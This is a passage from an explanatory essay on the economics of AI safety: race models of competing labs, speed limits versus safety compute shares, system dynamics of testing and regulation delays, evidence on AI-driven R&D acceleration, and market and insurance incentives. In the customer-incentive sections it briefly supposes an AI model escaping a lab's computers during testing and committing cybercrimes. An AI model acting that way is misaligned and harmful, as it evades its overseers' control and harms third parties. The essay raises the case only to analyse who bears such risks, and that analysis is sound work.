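| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row shows the common rule that is best for the labs. It does not account for what customers gain from better models or how much a catastrophe would harm everyone else.

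### Which force matters more

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. But if Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates will accept three times as much hazard for the same gain, including a better chance at the prize. Weakening either force therefore also reduces the effect of the other, and removing either one alone closes well over half of the gap.

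If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap shrinks to 21 points. The contest accounts for 69 percent of that gap if Gan removes the contest first, 20 percent if Gan removes it second, and 44 percent on average.

The contest's share falls because Gan infers the strength of the contest instead of measuring it. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research, then sets κ so that this is their best choice. The contest's share is whatever remains after accounting for waiting costs and the hazard externality. When catastrophe is less likely, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent, and those two already account for 0.75 of it. The results therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but they aren't evidence that it is that strong.

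### Why a speed limit does more than a safety share

Requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research lowers the risk under racing from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common speed limit lowers it to 4.1 percent. The speed limit alone achieves nearly all of this reduction, lowering the risk to 5.8 percent with the usual 5 percent safety share.

Safety knowledge is the rate of learning multiplied by time. Five times as much safety compute makes learning only 1.6 times as fast, because half of the learning doesn't depend on compute and the other half grows with the square root of compute. Labs also race faster in response, which shortens the takeoff period to about 16 months. The speed limit doesn't change the rate of learning but extends the takeoff period to 69 months.

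Under Gan's formulas, the labs' knowledge at the end of the period works out to 1.6 in the ordinary race, 2.2 with the larger safety share and 5.9 with the speed limit alone. That knowledge cuts the hazard at that point by 79, 89 and 99.7 percent, respectively.

Labs speed up under the safety rule because the extra knowledge reduces the remaining danger, so they gain less by waiting, while the prize is just as attractive. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the same formulas would give a risk of about 46 percent, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Gan finds that 26 to 34 percent of the benefit is lost when safety research becomes more productive instead of larger. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, to slow the race.

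Assuming that half of safety learning comes with time alone favors the speed limit. But even if all safety learning needed dedicated compute, increasing the safety share fivefold would make learning only 2.2 times as fast, while the speed limit makes the takeoff period almost four times as long.

A more serious difficulty is that the speed limit's large advantage depends on a slowdown lasting years, which would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. If a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best such rule lowers the risk only to 47 percent, not much better than the 53.6 percent under the safety rule.

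Regulators could also combine the two policies. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to spend at least 25 percent of their compute on safety research and at least 70 percent on serving customers. The minimum for customers acts as the speed limit, since it leaves at most 5 percent for capability research once the safety minimum is met. In Gan's model, this combination would lengthen the takeoff period to about 33 months and lower the risk to about 12 percent, provided that none of the safety work also advanced capability.

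### Restraint by one lab

If only one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained lab itself, which accounted for a third of the hazard. If its rivals hadn't responded, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

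Rivals might even speed up in response to a small act of restraint. When one lab slows, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a disaster, but extra speed also improves their odds by more than it did before. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't respond to very small changes. In the earlier two-lab example, this means b can be positive, negative or zero depending on the size of the prize.

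Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about one firm slowing down first. In their model, if a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). This can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be believable because, in Gan's model, each lab would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule.

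### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if each one publishes its capability findings immediately. They then all work from one shared frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the contest ends. The hazard externality also disappears, because a lab that moves the shared frontier bears all the hazard its research adds. Each lab therefore weighs the benefit of speed against the full danger, as under the common rule.

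This differs from the transparency in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where labs see how fast their rivals are moving but don't receive their discoveries. Most open releases also fall short of it. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long, and one that does some of its research in private regains a reason to speed up. Foreign rivals can also use published findings, a possibility Gan leaves out.

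The AI Futures Project proposes a more limited use of publication. Labs would publish the work they do with their required safety compute, because auditors may struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost of the research and share the results with its competitors.

### More labs

Adding labs makes each one race harder in Gan's baseline. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. Four labs put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 percent. With more labs, each one takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

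These figures assume that four labs moving at a given pace are no more dangerous than two. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, the pressure from the contest peaks at three labs, and a fourth can lead the others to slow down. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, for up to five labs, because more labs could cause a disaster.

Every new lab in Gan's model also brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In their model, once there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing towards AGI even though they expect it to be bad for them, because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they dropped out. Giving each firm more resources makes the arrival of AGI safer below that number and more dangerous above it.

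A limit on compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. Cautious public development can also help in this model, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care.

### Cheaper or dearer compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, examines the price of compute. Labs buy as much as they want and divide it between performance and safety. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total performance. The odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

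Xₛ^α / Xₚ^(θβ)

where Xₛ is its compute for safety and Xₚ its compute for performance. The numbers α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab quadruples both kinds of compute. Its odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 percent if θ is 1.5 but rise by 41 percent if θ is 0.5. When the labs are identical, a higher price for compute, such as one caused by a tax on chips, improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, and nobody has settled whether it is.

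A government could also subsidise compute for a single lab. A small subsidy can make matters worse, since the lab may spend it on performance. With a large enough subsidy, the lab can be almost perfectly safe and still win, because its rivals can no longer compete. This assumes that the lab values performance only as a way to win. If it also wanted better AI for its own sake, it might keep prioritising performance even after its rivals could no longer compete.

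A subsidy of ordinary size can backfire if it goes to the lab that expects to lose more from a disaster, because the less worried lab may cut safety to keep up. Subsidising the less worried lab instead takes some of the pressure off it, and the more worried lab is less willing to cut safety in response. Jensen and colleagues find this for many, but not all, of the values they try. They solve the model numerically and test their claims at selected values, so they have not proved that these patterns hold in general.

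### Customers or capability research

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking additional safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The paper considers a single lab whose regulator controls how it divides its compute, so the lab can't respond by racing harder. In most of the examples, the regulator limits customers' loss of service to 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period.

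Taking compute from customers gives them less service now but causes no delays. Taking it from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more per unit of compute, because safety knowledge has more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the takeoff period ends.

If customers could eventually use all of that compute, their share would rise from 45 to 95 percent and delay would lose a lot of value, so the extra safety compute should come from customers. If their share stayed at 45 percent, the extra safety compute should come from capability research. The two sources are equally good if the share rises to 63.5 percent.

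The answer also depends on how labs divide their compute today. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent, a lab gives up less by taking compute for safety from that research than from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's filings show that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. From those figures, Gan concludes that the compute for safety should come from capability research. But the remainder also includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

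How much customers value more compute is also uncertain. Gan assumes that quadrupling their compute doubles its value to them. If doubling the value took sixteen times as much compute, the lab would always give up less by taking compute from capability research than from customers, because customers would lose a lot when their compute was cut.

Safety work lowers the risk more when more of it is done early. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent of compute, with customers bearing the loss, lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. A schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and falls to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability lowers it to 51 percent, with the same loss to customers. Early safety work protects against all the later dangers, and customers lose less from it because the models are weaker and the lab has less compute at that stage. If the starting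 risk is 25 percent, early safety work lowers it to 14 percent.

### Where the numbers stop working

The AI Futures Project gave its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to align. It also plans to revise its forecasts regularly. Its example includes a risk of about 40 percent if regulators capped the danger from each company. Gan treats this figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. That choice matters a great deal because, if delay brought no extra safety knowledge, it would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

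The model can't reproduce the assumed race if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and the median forecasts that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months. A nine-month takeoff has the same total danger in fewer months, so a lab avoids more of it by speeding up. A lab whose rivals put 50 percent of their compute into capability research would then do better by almost stopping or by racing as hard as it could. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest at its original value, all the labs race as hard as they can, and the contest explains about as much of the risk gap as before.

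The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because the loss from waiting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past 50 percent even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

The race model is also limited as an account of safety investment because its labs don't choose how much to invest in safety. Each lab picks its research share only once, so it can't respond to its rivals as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibria. Gan fixes the safety share because labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers and would otherwise move all the compute used for that into safety. Real labs need revenue from customers to pay for their next models, so the model can't predict whether competition would shrink their safety budgets.

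## Capability growth, safety research and delayed regulation as stocks and flows

In system dynamics models, unlike in Gan's race, labs keep adjusting their safety work as conditions change, so these models can show damage that builds up slowly. Safety work accumulates or becomes outdated over months, regulators respond late, and several loops run at once, so the dominant loop may change over time.

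### Cutting prevention to meet a deadline

The capability trap comes from research on how companies improve their own processes, where "capability" means what an organisation can do, not what an AI model can do. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes managers whose teams are falling behind. Such a manager can shift time from improving the team's methods to producing output. Output rises at once, but the damage to the team's methods appears later. By then the team is further behind, and the manager has a reason to cut improvement time again.

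Prevention is also hard to defend inside a company. *Superstitious Learning*, in The Systems Thinker, explains that defects are easy to see and quick to repair, whereas improvement takes longer and may not work, and that companies tend to reward the people who fix urgent problems. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) studied one firm's attempt to improve two of its core processes, so it can show how the trap works but not how common it is.

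An example with invented numbers shows how a lab's testing team could fall into the trap. Suppose its tests catch 80 percent of serious problems before release. The team spends 40 percent of its time on the next release. Handling incidents takes another 16 percent, and would take 80 percent if the tests caught nothing. That leaves 44 percent for building new tests. If the whole team built tests, it would add 10 percentage points of coverage a month, so it now adds 4.4. Newer models make a twentieth of the existing coverage obsolete each month, a loss of 4.0 points, so the team is just keeping up.

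When the company brings a release forward, release work takes 60 percent of the team's time, and the team makes room by building fewer tests. In the first month coverage drops by less than 2 points and incident work rises by about 1 point, so the cut seems to do little harm. After six months coverage is 69 percent, and if the rush ends then, the team can still recover, though very slowly. After twelve months coverage is 57 percent and incidents take 34 percent of the team's time. Even if release work then returns to 40 percent, tests become obsolete faster than the team can build them. Coverage keeps falling, and about four years later incidents leave no time for new tests.

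The tipping point is at 67 percent coverage, which the team reaches after seven and a half months of rushing. Past that point, the longer the lab waits, the more extra staff it needs to stop the decline. Right after the twelve-month rush, it would need extra staff equal to 3 percent of the team, and two years later it would need 6 percent.

### Standards that follow past practice

A testing budget can also shrink without any incidents. An organisation that misses its own standard can close the gap by lowering the standard, a pattern that system dynamics researchers call eroding goals.

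Suppose a lab aims to test each model for eight weeks, but deadlines always cut testing to 90 percent of the target. The first model gets 7.2 weeks. The lab then sets its next target halfway between the old target and the actual testing time, at 7.6 weeks. Each target is 5 percent lower than the last, and after fourteen releases it has fallen to 3.9 weeks, although nobody decided to halve it. If the lab had kept its target at eight weeks, every model would have had 7.2 weeks of testing, despite the same deadlines.

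The same thing can happen between companies if each lab bases its standard on what its rivals did last time. In the two-lab example, a is then zero, and if b is below 1, both labs drift towards no safety investment, however closely they match each other. A standard needs support from outside the loop, such as a law, a contract or a fixed requirement for models above a certain capability.

Better tools may let a lab run the same tests in less time, so a shorter testing period doesn't prove that the lab's goals are eroding. The amount of testing a lab completes would be a better measure than the number of weeks it spends testing.

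### Capability, harm and regulation in one model

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, combines feedback loops inside labs with loops that run through politics. They built the model for AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and described it in June 2026. The model puts most quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full AGI, the point at which many of its assumptions stop holding.

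Capability growth reinforces itself because better AI gives researchers better tools and attracts investment. It also helps safety researchers, who get better tools and more advanced models to study. This increases what WillPetillo and colleagues call absolute control capacity, meaning how powerful a system people could control. But stronger systems are harder to control, so the people in charge may end up with less control in practice.

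Suppose capability starts at 12 and control capacity at 10, on some common scale, and AI helps both double every year. The gap grows from 2 to 4 to 8, even though both grow at the same rate. If danger depends on the size of the gap, safety research has to grow faster than capability to keep danger constant, but equal growth is enough if danger depends on the ratio of capability to control capacity. Which assumption a model makes can determine whether it predicts that faster AI research is safe.

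In the political loop, more capable AI harms society now and raises the risk of losing control later. Both lead to public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capability. This is a balancing loop, and activists can speed it up. A reinforcing loop works against it. Faster AI development makes the economy more dependent on AI, the industry spends more on lobbying against a pause, and development continues. Voluntary commitments can also weaken the balancing loop by making binding rules seem less necessary.

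Each step from harm to regulation loses some of the pressure and adds some delay. In a hypothetical chain of five steps that each pass on 80 percent of the pressure, only about 33 percent reaches the end. A step can also amplify the pressure, for example if the public overreacts to an incident or politicians act before voters demand it. WillPetillo and colleagues think modest transparency laws may matter more than they appear to, because they could help the government respond faster to a later incident.

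### How strong a brake has to be

WillPetillo and colleagues also built a much smaller model with two stocks, a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that holds it back. Let C be AI capability, L the limiter and G = C − L the gap between them. One way to write the model is

dC/dt = a·G

dL/dt = k·G

where a is how strongly the gap feeds capability growth and k is how strongly it prompts new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

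dG/dt = (a − k)·G, so G(t) = G₀·exp((a − k)t)

where G₀ is the initial gap. Capability grows exponentially if k is below a, because the gap keeps widening. If the two are equal, the gap stays the same and capability grows in a straight line. If k is larger, the gap closes and capability levels off after rising by a·G₀/(k − a).

The table shows how much capability rises when a is 0.5 a year and the initial gap is 1.

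| k per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limiter) | 11.2 | 147 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 22.4 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | No limit |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A regulator with k at 0.25 adds more limits each year than the year before but never catches up. Counting new rules is therefore a poor way to judge whether regulation is working. A larger initial gap scales up all the numbers but doesn't change which rows level off.

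### What a delay does to the brake

The limiter in these equations responds instantly. Suppose instead that it responds to the gap as it was T years ago, because people need time to notice a problem, agree on a rule and enforce it. The gap then follows

dG/dt = a·G(t) − k·G(t − T)

With a short delay, the gap closes smoothly. With a longer one, limits keep tightening for a while after the gap has closed, so the gap swings below zero and back. There is a critical delay at which the swings neither shrink nor grow. A steady swing of the form cos(ωt) satisfies the equation only if k·cos(ωT) = a and k·sin(ωT) = ω. Squaring and adding these gives ω = √(k² − a²), and the critical delay is

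T = arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²)

with the angle in radians. For a = 0.5 and k = 1, this is 1.2 years. Beyond that, each swing is larger than the last and the brake no longer stabilises anything, although k is twice as large as a.

In the equations, capability falls whenever the gap is negative. Labs rarely lose abilities they have already built, so holding capability at its first peak is more realistic. The next table shows how high that peak is if a gap of 1 opens suddenly.

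| Delay | Rise in capability before it stops |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 1.6 |
| 1.2 years | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 4.8 |
| 3 years | 16.5 |

In this version, each further year of delay does much more harm than the one before, but the limiter doesn't fail suddenly at 1.2 years. If the delay is longer than about 5.4 years, the limiter never catches up.

Stronger regulation only partly makes up for delay. At k = 2 and a delay of one year, capability rises by 1.04 before it stops, instead of 1.6. But the critical delay falls to 0.7 years, because a stronger regulator overshoots more when it acts on old information. Lawmakers would end up with stricter rules than they intended, which could give the industry a good argument for repealing them.

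### Tests that fall behind the models

Part of the delay comes from not knowing how dangerous the newest systems are. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests that estimates this. They rank dangers on a single scale, y, and let r(y) be how sensitive the tests are to danger at each level. The estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. If a system has reached level y, the chance that the tests miss its crossing of a threshold y* is

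exp(−R)

where R is the sensitivity r added up over all levels between y* and y.

Suppose the threshold is 5, a system has reached 10, and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. Then R is 2.5 and the tests miss the crossing 8 percent of the time. If sensitivity is only 0.1 above level 6 because the evaluators lacked the resources to build tests for dangers there, R falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 41 percent. Very good tests just above the threshold can make up for this. Raising the sensitivity between levels 5 and 6 to 2 lowers the chance of a miss to 9 percent.

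Bova and colleagues then simulate a market in which competition pushes down investment in new tests as AI becomes more capable and more profitable. At first the estimates improve, because early funding has paid for tests of dangers that no system has reached yet. Then AI systems outgrow those tests. In the simulation, the error in the estimate jumps just after AI passes the danger threshold, and the tests will probably fail to detect that it has done so. The early accuracy makes this worse, since it can convince people that they understand the danger well.

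Bova and colleagues assume that investment falls, based on earlier race models, including those of Armstrong and Han, and they choose the numbers for illustration. Their simulation therefore supports a claim about what happens if labs cut investment in tests, but provides no new evidence that competition makes them do so. The model also leaves out false alarms, so its tests can underestimate danger but not overestimate it.

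Testing is also part of a reinforcing loop. Bova and colleagues warn that when tests find little sign of danger, labs and governments may spend less on testing and encourage faster progress. Here the absence of bad news causes the cut, whereas in the capability trap incidents take up the time that the team needs for prevention. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also find that a late start leaves less time to build the tests and less information about which ones to build.

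A case from 2026 shows how a crossing might go unrecognised. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on November 5, almost four months later. If the critical delay were 1.2 years, as in the example above, that lag would use up more than a quarter of the available time before anyone had begun to write a rule.

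### How strongly capability feeds itself

The value of *a* matters as much as the delay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public evidence on it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

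Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

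*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the improvement rate grows with the square root of labour, so the lab needs four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Kwa (2026) had earlier estimated only that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, based on an eightfold increase in merged code, and others at METR disagreed with that estimate.

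The gap between ten times the labour and twice the progress shows how much of the gain is lost within the loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link. It also counts against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments had already made extra labour useless, although such a shortage could still appear later. Whether progress would keep accelerating after AI had fully automated AI research "could go either way".

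Cotra puts more weight on compounding and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That supports Cotra's near-term concern, but the loop could still reach a limit after that year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI labour deserves most of the credit. Researchers who produce more ideas need more compute to test them, so a lab with better AI has a strong incentive to expand its research compute as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

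labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both labour and research compute doubles it. After counting the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but research compute also includes the many smaller experiments labs run to test ideas. If Tadepalli is right, the loop depends heavily on research compute, a physical input, and regulators could weaken the loop by limiting it.

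Capability growth also feeds itself through revenue, because better models bring in more money, which pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, so competition makes it harder to measure how fast developers are advancing. The assessment also provides little evidence on whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capability and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment.

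### Guesses turned into numbers

Critics of system dynamics object that it gives poorly understood ideas a false precision. "Public grievance", for example, has no natural unit, but a value of 0.4 in a model can look like a measurement. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that building their model forced them to make each assumption precise enough to calculate with, which showed them how many of their beliefs they had never examined. They treat the diagram of causes as the main product and use the simulation mostly to check that the diagram is consistent.

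This is a good defence of building such models, but a weaker one of trusting their output. If a simulation produced an implausible outcome, WillPetillo and colleagues took that as a reason to reconsider the logic behind it. A model adjusted this way will tend to match its builders' expectations, so the match isn't evidence that those expectations are right. Its results could still surprise them on questions they hadn't used to adjust it.

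Varying each number over a reasonable range and checking which results hold, known as a sensitivity analysis, would help show which conclusions depend on a particular guess. WillPetillo and colleagues left this for future work because they had limited time and tools.

The small capacity-limiter model is simple enough to use for this test. The table keeps k at 1 a year, with no delay, and assumes that a was 0.5 before AI began to speed up research. It then multiplies a by different estimates from METR's assessment. Benchmark scores aren't the same as capability in the model, so this only tests how much the uncertainty matters.

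| Acceleration | a per year | Long-run rise in capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 times | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 times | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 times | 0.95 | 19 |
| 2.9 times | 1.45 | No limit |

At the low end of METR's range, the same regulator stops capability growth almost as early as before. At the central estimate, capability rises nineteen times as far, and at the high end the regulator never stops it. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to a, even though a is the only number in the model with some direct evidence behind it. In every row, limits can hold capability back only if they grow faster than it does.

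## When customers, insurers and staff reward safety

In most of the models so far, safety slows a lab down or costs it money. But safety can also benefit a lab if it wins customers, lowers insurance premiums or attracts staff. How much the lab benefits depends on who gets hurt when something goes wrong. Suppose a travel agency runs a chatbot on a lab's AI model, and the chatbot reveals one traveller's bookings to another. The agency loses business and may switch to a different lab. Now suppose an AI model escapes from a lab's computers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Most of the victims never bought anything from the lab, so they can't punish it by going elsewhere.

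Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, which harm customers, from non-product accidents, such as an AI system's escape, which harm third parties. Trout expects competition to prevent many product accidents. For example, a lab that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, so labs have good reason to work on the problem. A lab that makes a rare catastrophe less likely has no comparable improvement to show its customers.

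### Why business customers pay for safer models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes how product safety can be profitable. One lab sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The lab first decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the lab, chooses how much safety data of its own to add, and decides how much of its product to sell. When accidents happen, only the firms lose reputation or face penalties.

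More safety data means fewer accidents, but each addition helps less than the one before. A firm therefore aims for a total of

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is the cost of accidents when safety data is scarce, β is how quickly data reduces that cost, A is how much profit the firm loses when its unit costs rise, and λ is the price of data. The firm counts the lab's safety data towards this target, at a discount because the data is less relevant to its own business, and makes up the difference.

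The lab has a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay a higher fee for it. But the lab bears the full cost of its safety work and keeps only part of that saving, depending on its bargaining power, so it may invest less than would be best for the lab and the agencies together. The agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, after the lab has made its investment.

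Competition pushes the agencies' targets in opposite directions. An agency with fewer leaks has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. This benefits the agency but not the industry, so agencies invest more than would maximise their joint profits. But each agency sells less when it has more rivals, so it gains less from lowering its unit costs. The table applies the paper's formulas to firms with moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5) and β = 1. The level that two competing firms choose is set at 100.

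| Competing firms | Safety level they choose | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

More competition widens the gap between the level of safety firms choose and the level that would maximise their profits, but it also lowers the level they choose. These figures apply while the firms are still adding their own safety data. If the lab has enough customers, it may do all the safety work itself, because one improvement to its model benefits every firm that uses it.

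Market welfare here means profits plus what consumers gain from their purchases. It leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which the paper considers only in an appendix. The harm to the traveller whose bookings leaked therefore counts only through the agency's losses. In the table, ten firms choose slightly more safety than the level that maximises market welfare, but this doesn't show that travellers have too much protection.

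The model also excludes catastrophic risks and has only one lab, so it can't show whether customers' demand for safety would outweigh a race between labs. Its formula does suggest why the escaping AI model is a harder case. If a disaster would cost the business customers nothing, b and their target are both zero, so they would pay the lab nothing extra to prevent it.

### What audits, fines and subsidies change

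A regulator can increase b by fining firms for accidents, or reduce λ by subsidising safety data. With β = 1, doubling b or halving λ raises the firms' target by 41 percent. Fines reduce profits and may slow AI adoption, while subsidies cost public money. A subsidy also has to go to whoever is supplying the marginal safety data. If the agencies are adding to the lab's data, a modest subsidy to the lab leads the agencies to add less and leaves the total unchanged.

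The same thing can happen with an audit of the lab. Suppose the agencies want 100 units of safety data and the lab contributes 40. If an auditor makes the lab contribute 70, the agencies cut their share from 60 to 30, and leaks are as likely as before. The audit may still save money, because the lab does once what each agency would have done separately. To make the chatbots safer, the regulator would have to demand more than 100 units from the lab or set a minimum above 100 for the finished product. Very strict requirements could make the agencies stop using the model or drive the lab out of the market.

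A model that escapes during testing has not yet reached customers, so customers can't offset a stricter audit by doing less themselves. An audit of the lab could therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe even when it would do nothing about leaks, but only if auditors can find the danger. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

### Putting a price on a disaster

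Insurance could make an AI company pay for a risk before a disaster happens. A company with $2 billion in assets might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage for which it would be liable. It can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $20 million a year, although the expected damage is $200 million. A precaution that halves that chance is worth only $10 million a year to the company. If the company had to insure the full amount, at a premium equal to the expected damage, the same precaution would save it $100 million a year.

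A company that can't pay what a court might order is "judgment-proof". It has no reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily, so the government would have to require it. Trout cites research on environmental damage that found compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

Insurance can also weaken a lab's incentive to take precautions. If the insurer can't tell a careful lab from a careless one, the premium stays the same whatever the lab does. The precaution then saves the lab nothing, so even the original $10 million incentive disappears. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover dangerous practices. Some have instead charged too little to win business, or accepted superficial compliance checks as evidence of care.

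Using figures from 2025, Trout concludes that the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, so insolvency isn't the industry's main problem. Trout worries more about the race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that also benefits competitors. One lab's accident could also ruin the reputation of every lab.

Accurate premiums alone wouldn't remove the pressure to race, because a lab would still have to weigh safety against speed. To do that, insurers would have to demand specific precautions or pay for safety research. They may be more willing than labs, since an insurer that covers several rivals doesn't mind which one wins. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

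Existing insurance mostly covers the smaller risks. In late 2025, Trout judged that it would pay for most of the harm AI had caused so far, which suggests a policy might cover the travel agency's leak, although more insurers were starting to exclude AI. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout for each claim. Even the largest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and nobody can insure against human extinction. Trout argues that insurance could still reduce the risk of extinction if the precautions that prevent smaller catastrophes also help against the largest ones.

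Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement that the leading developers insure against catastrophes. Ideally, they would jointly own one specialised insurer that covered them all. Each developer would share the others' losses and so have a reason to care about their safety. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since the risk would then stay inside the company. A single insurer could also fund safety research without rival insurers benefiting. However, it would have little experience on which to base premiums, and could charge only for harm that the law made developers pay for. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from such a policy.

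### Users who trust and users who check

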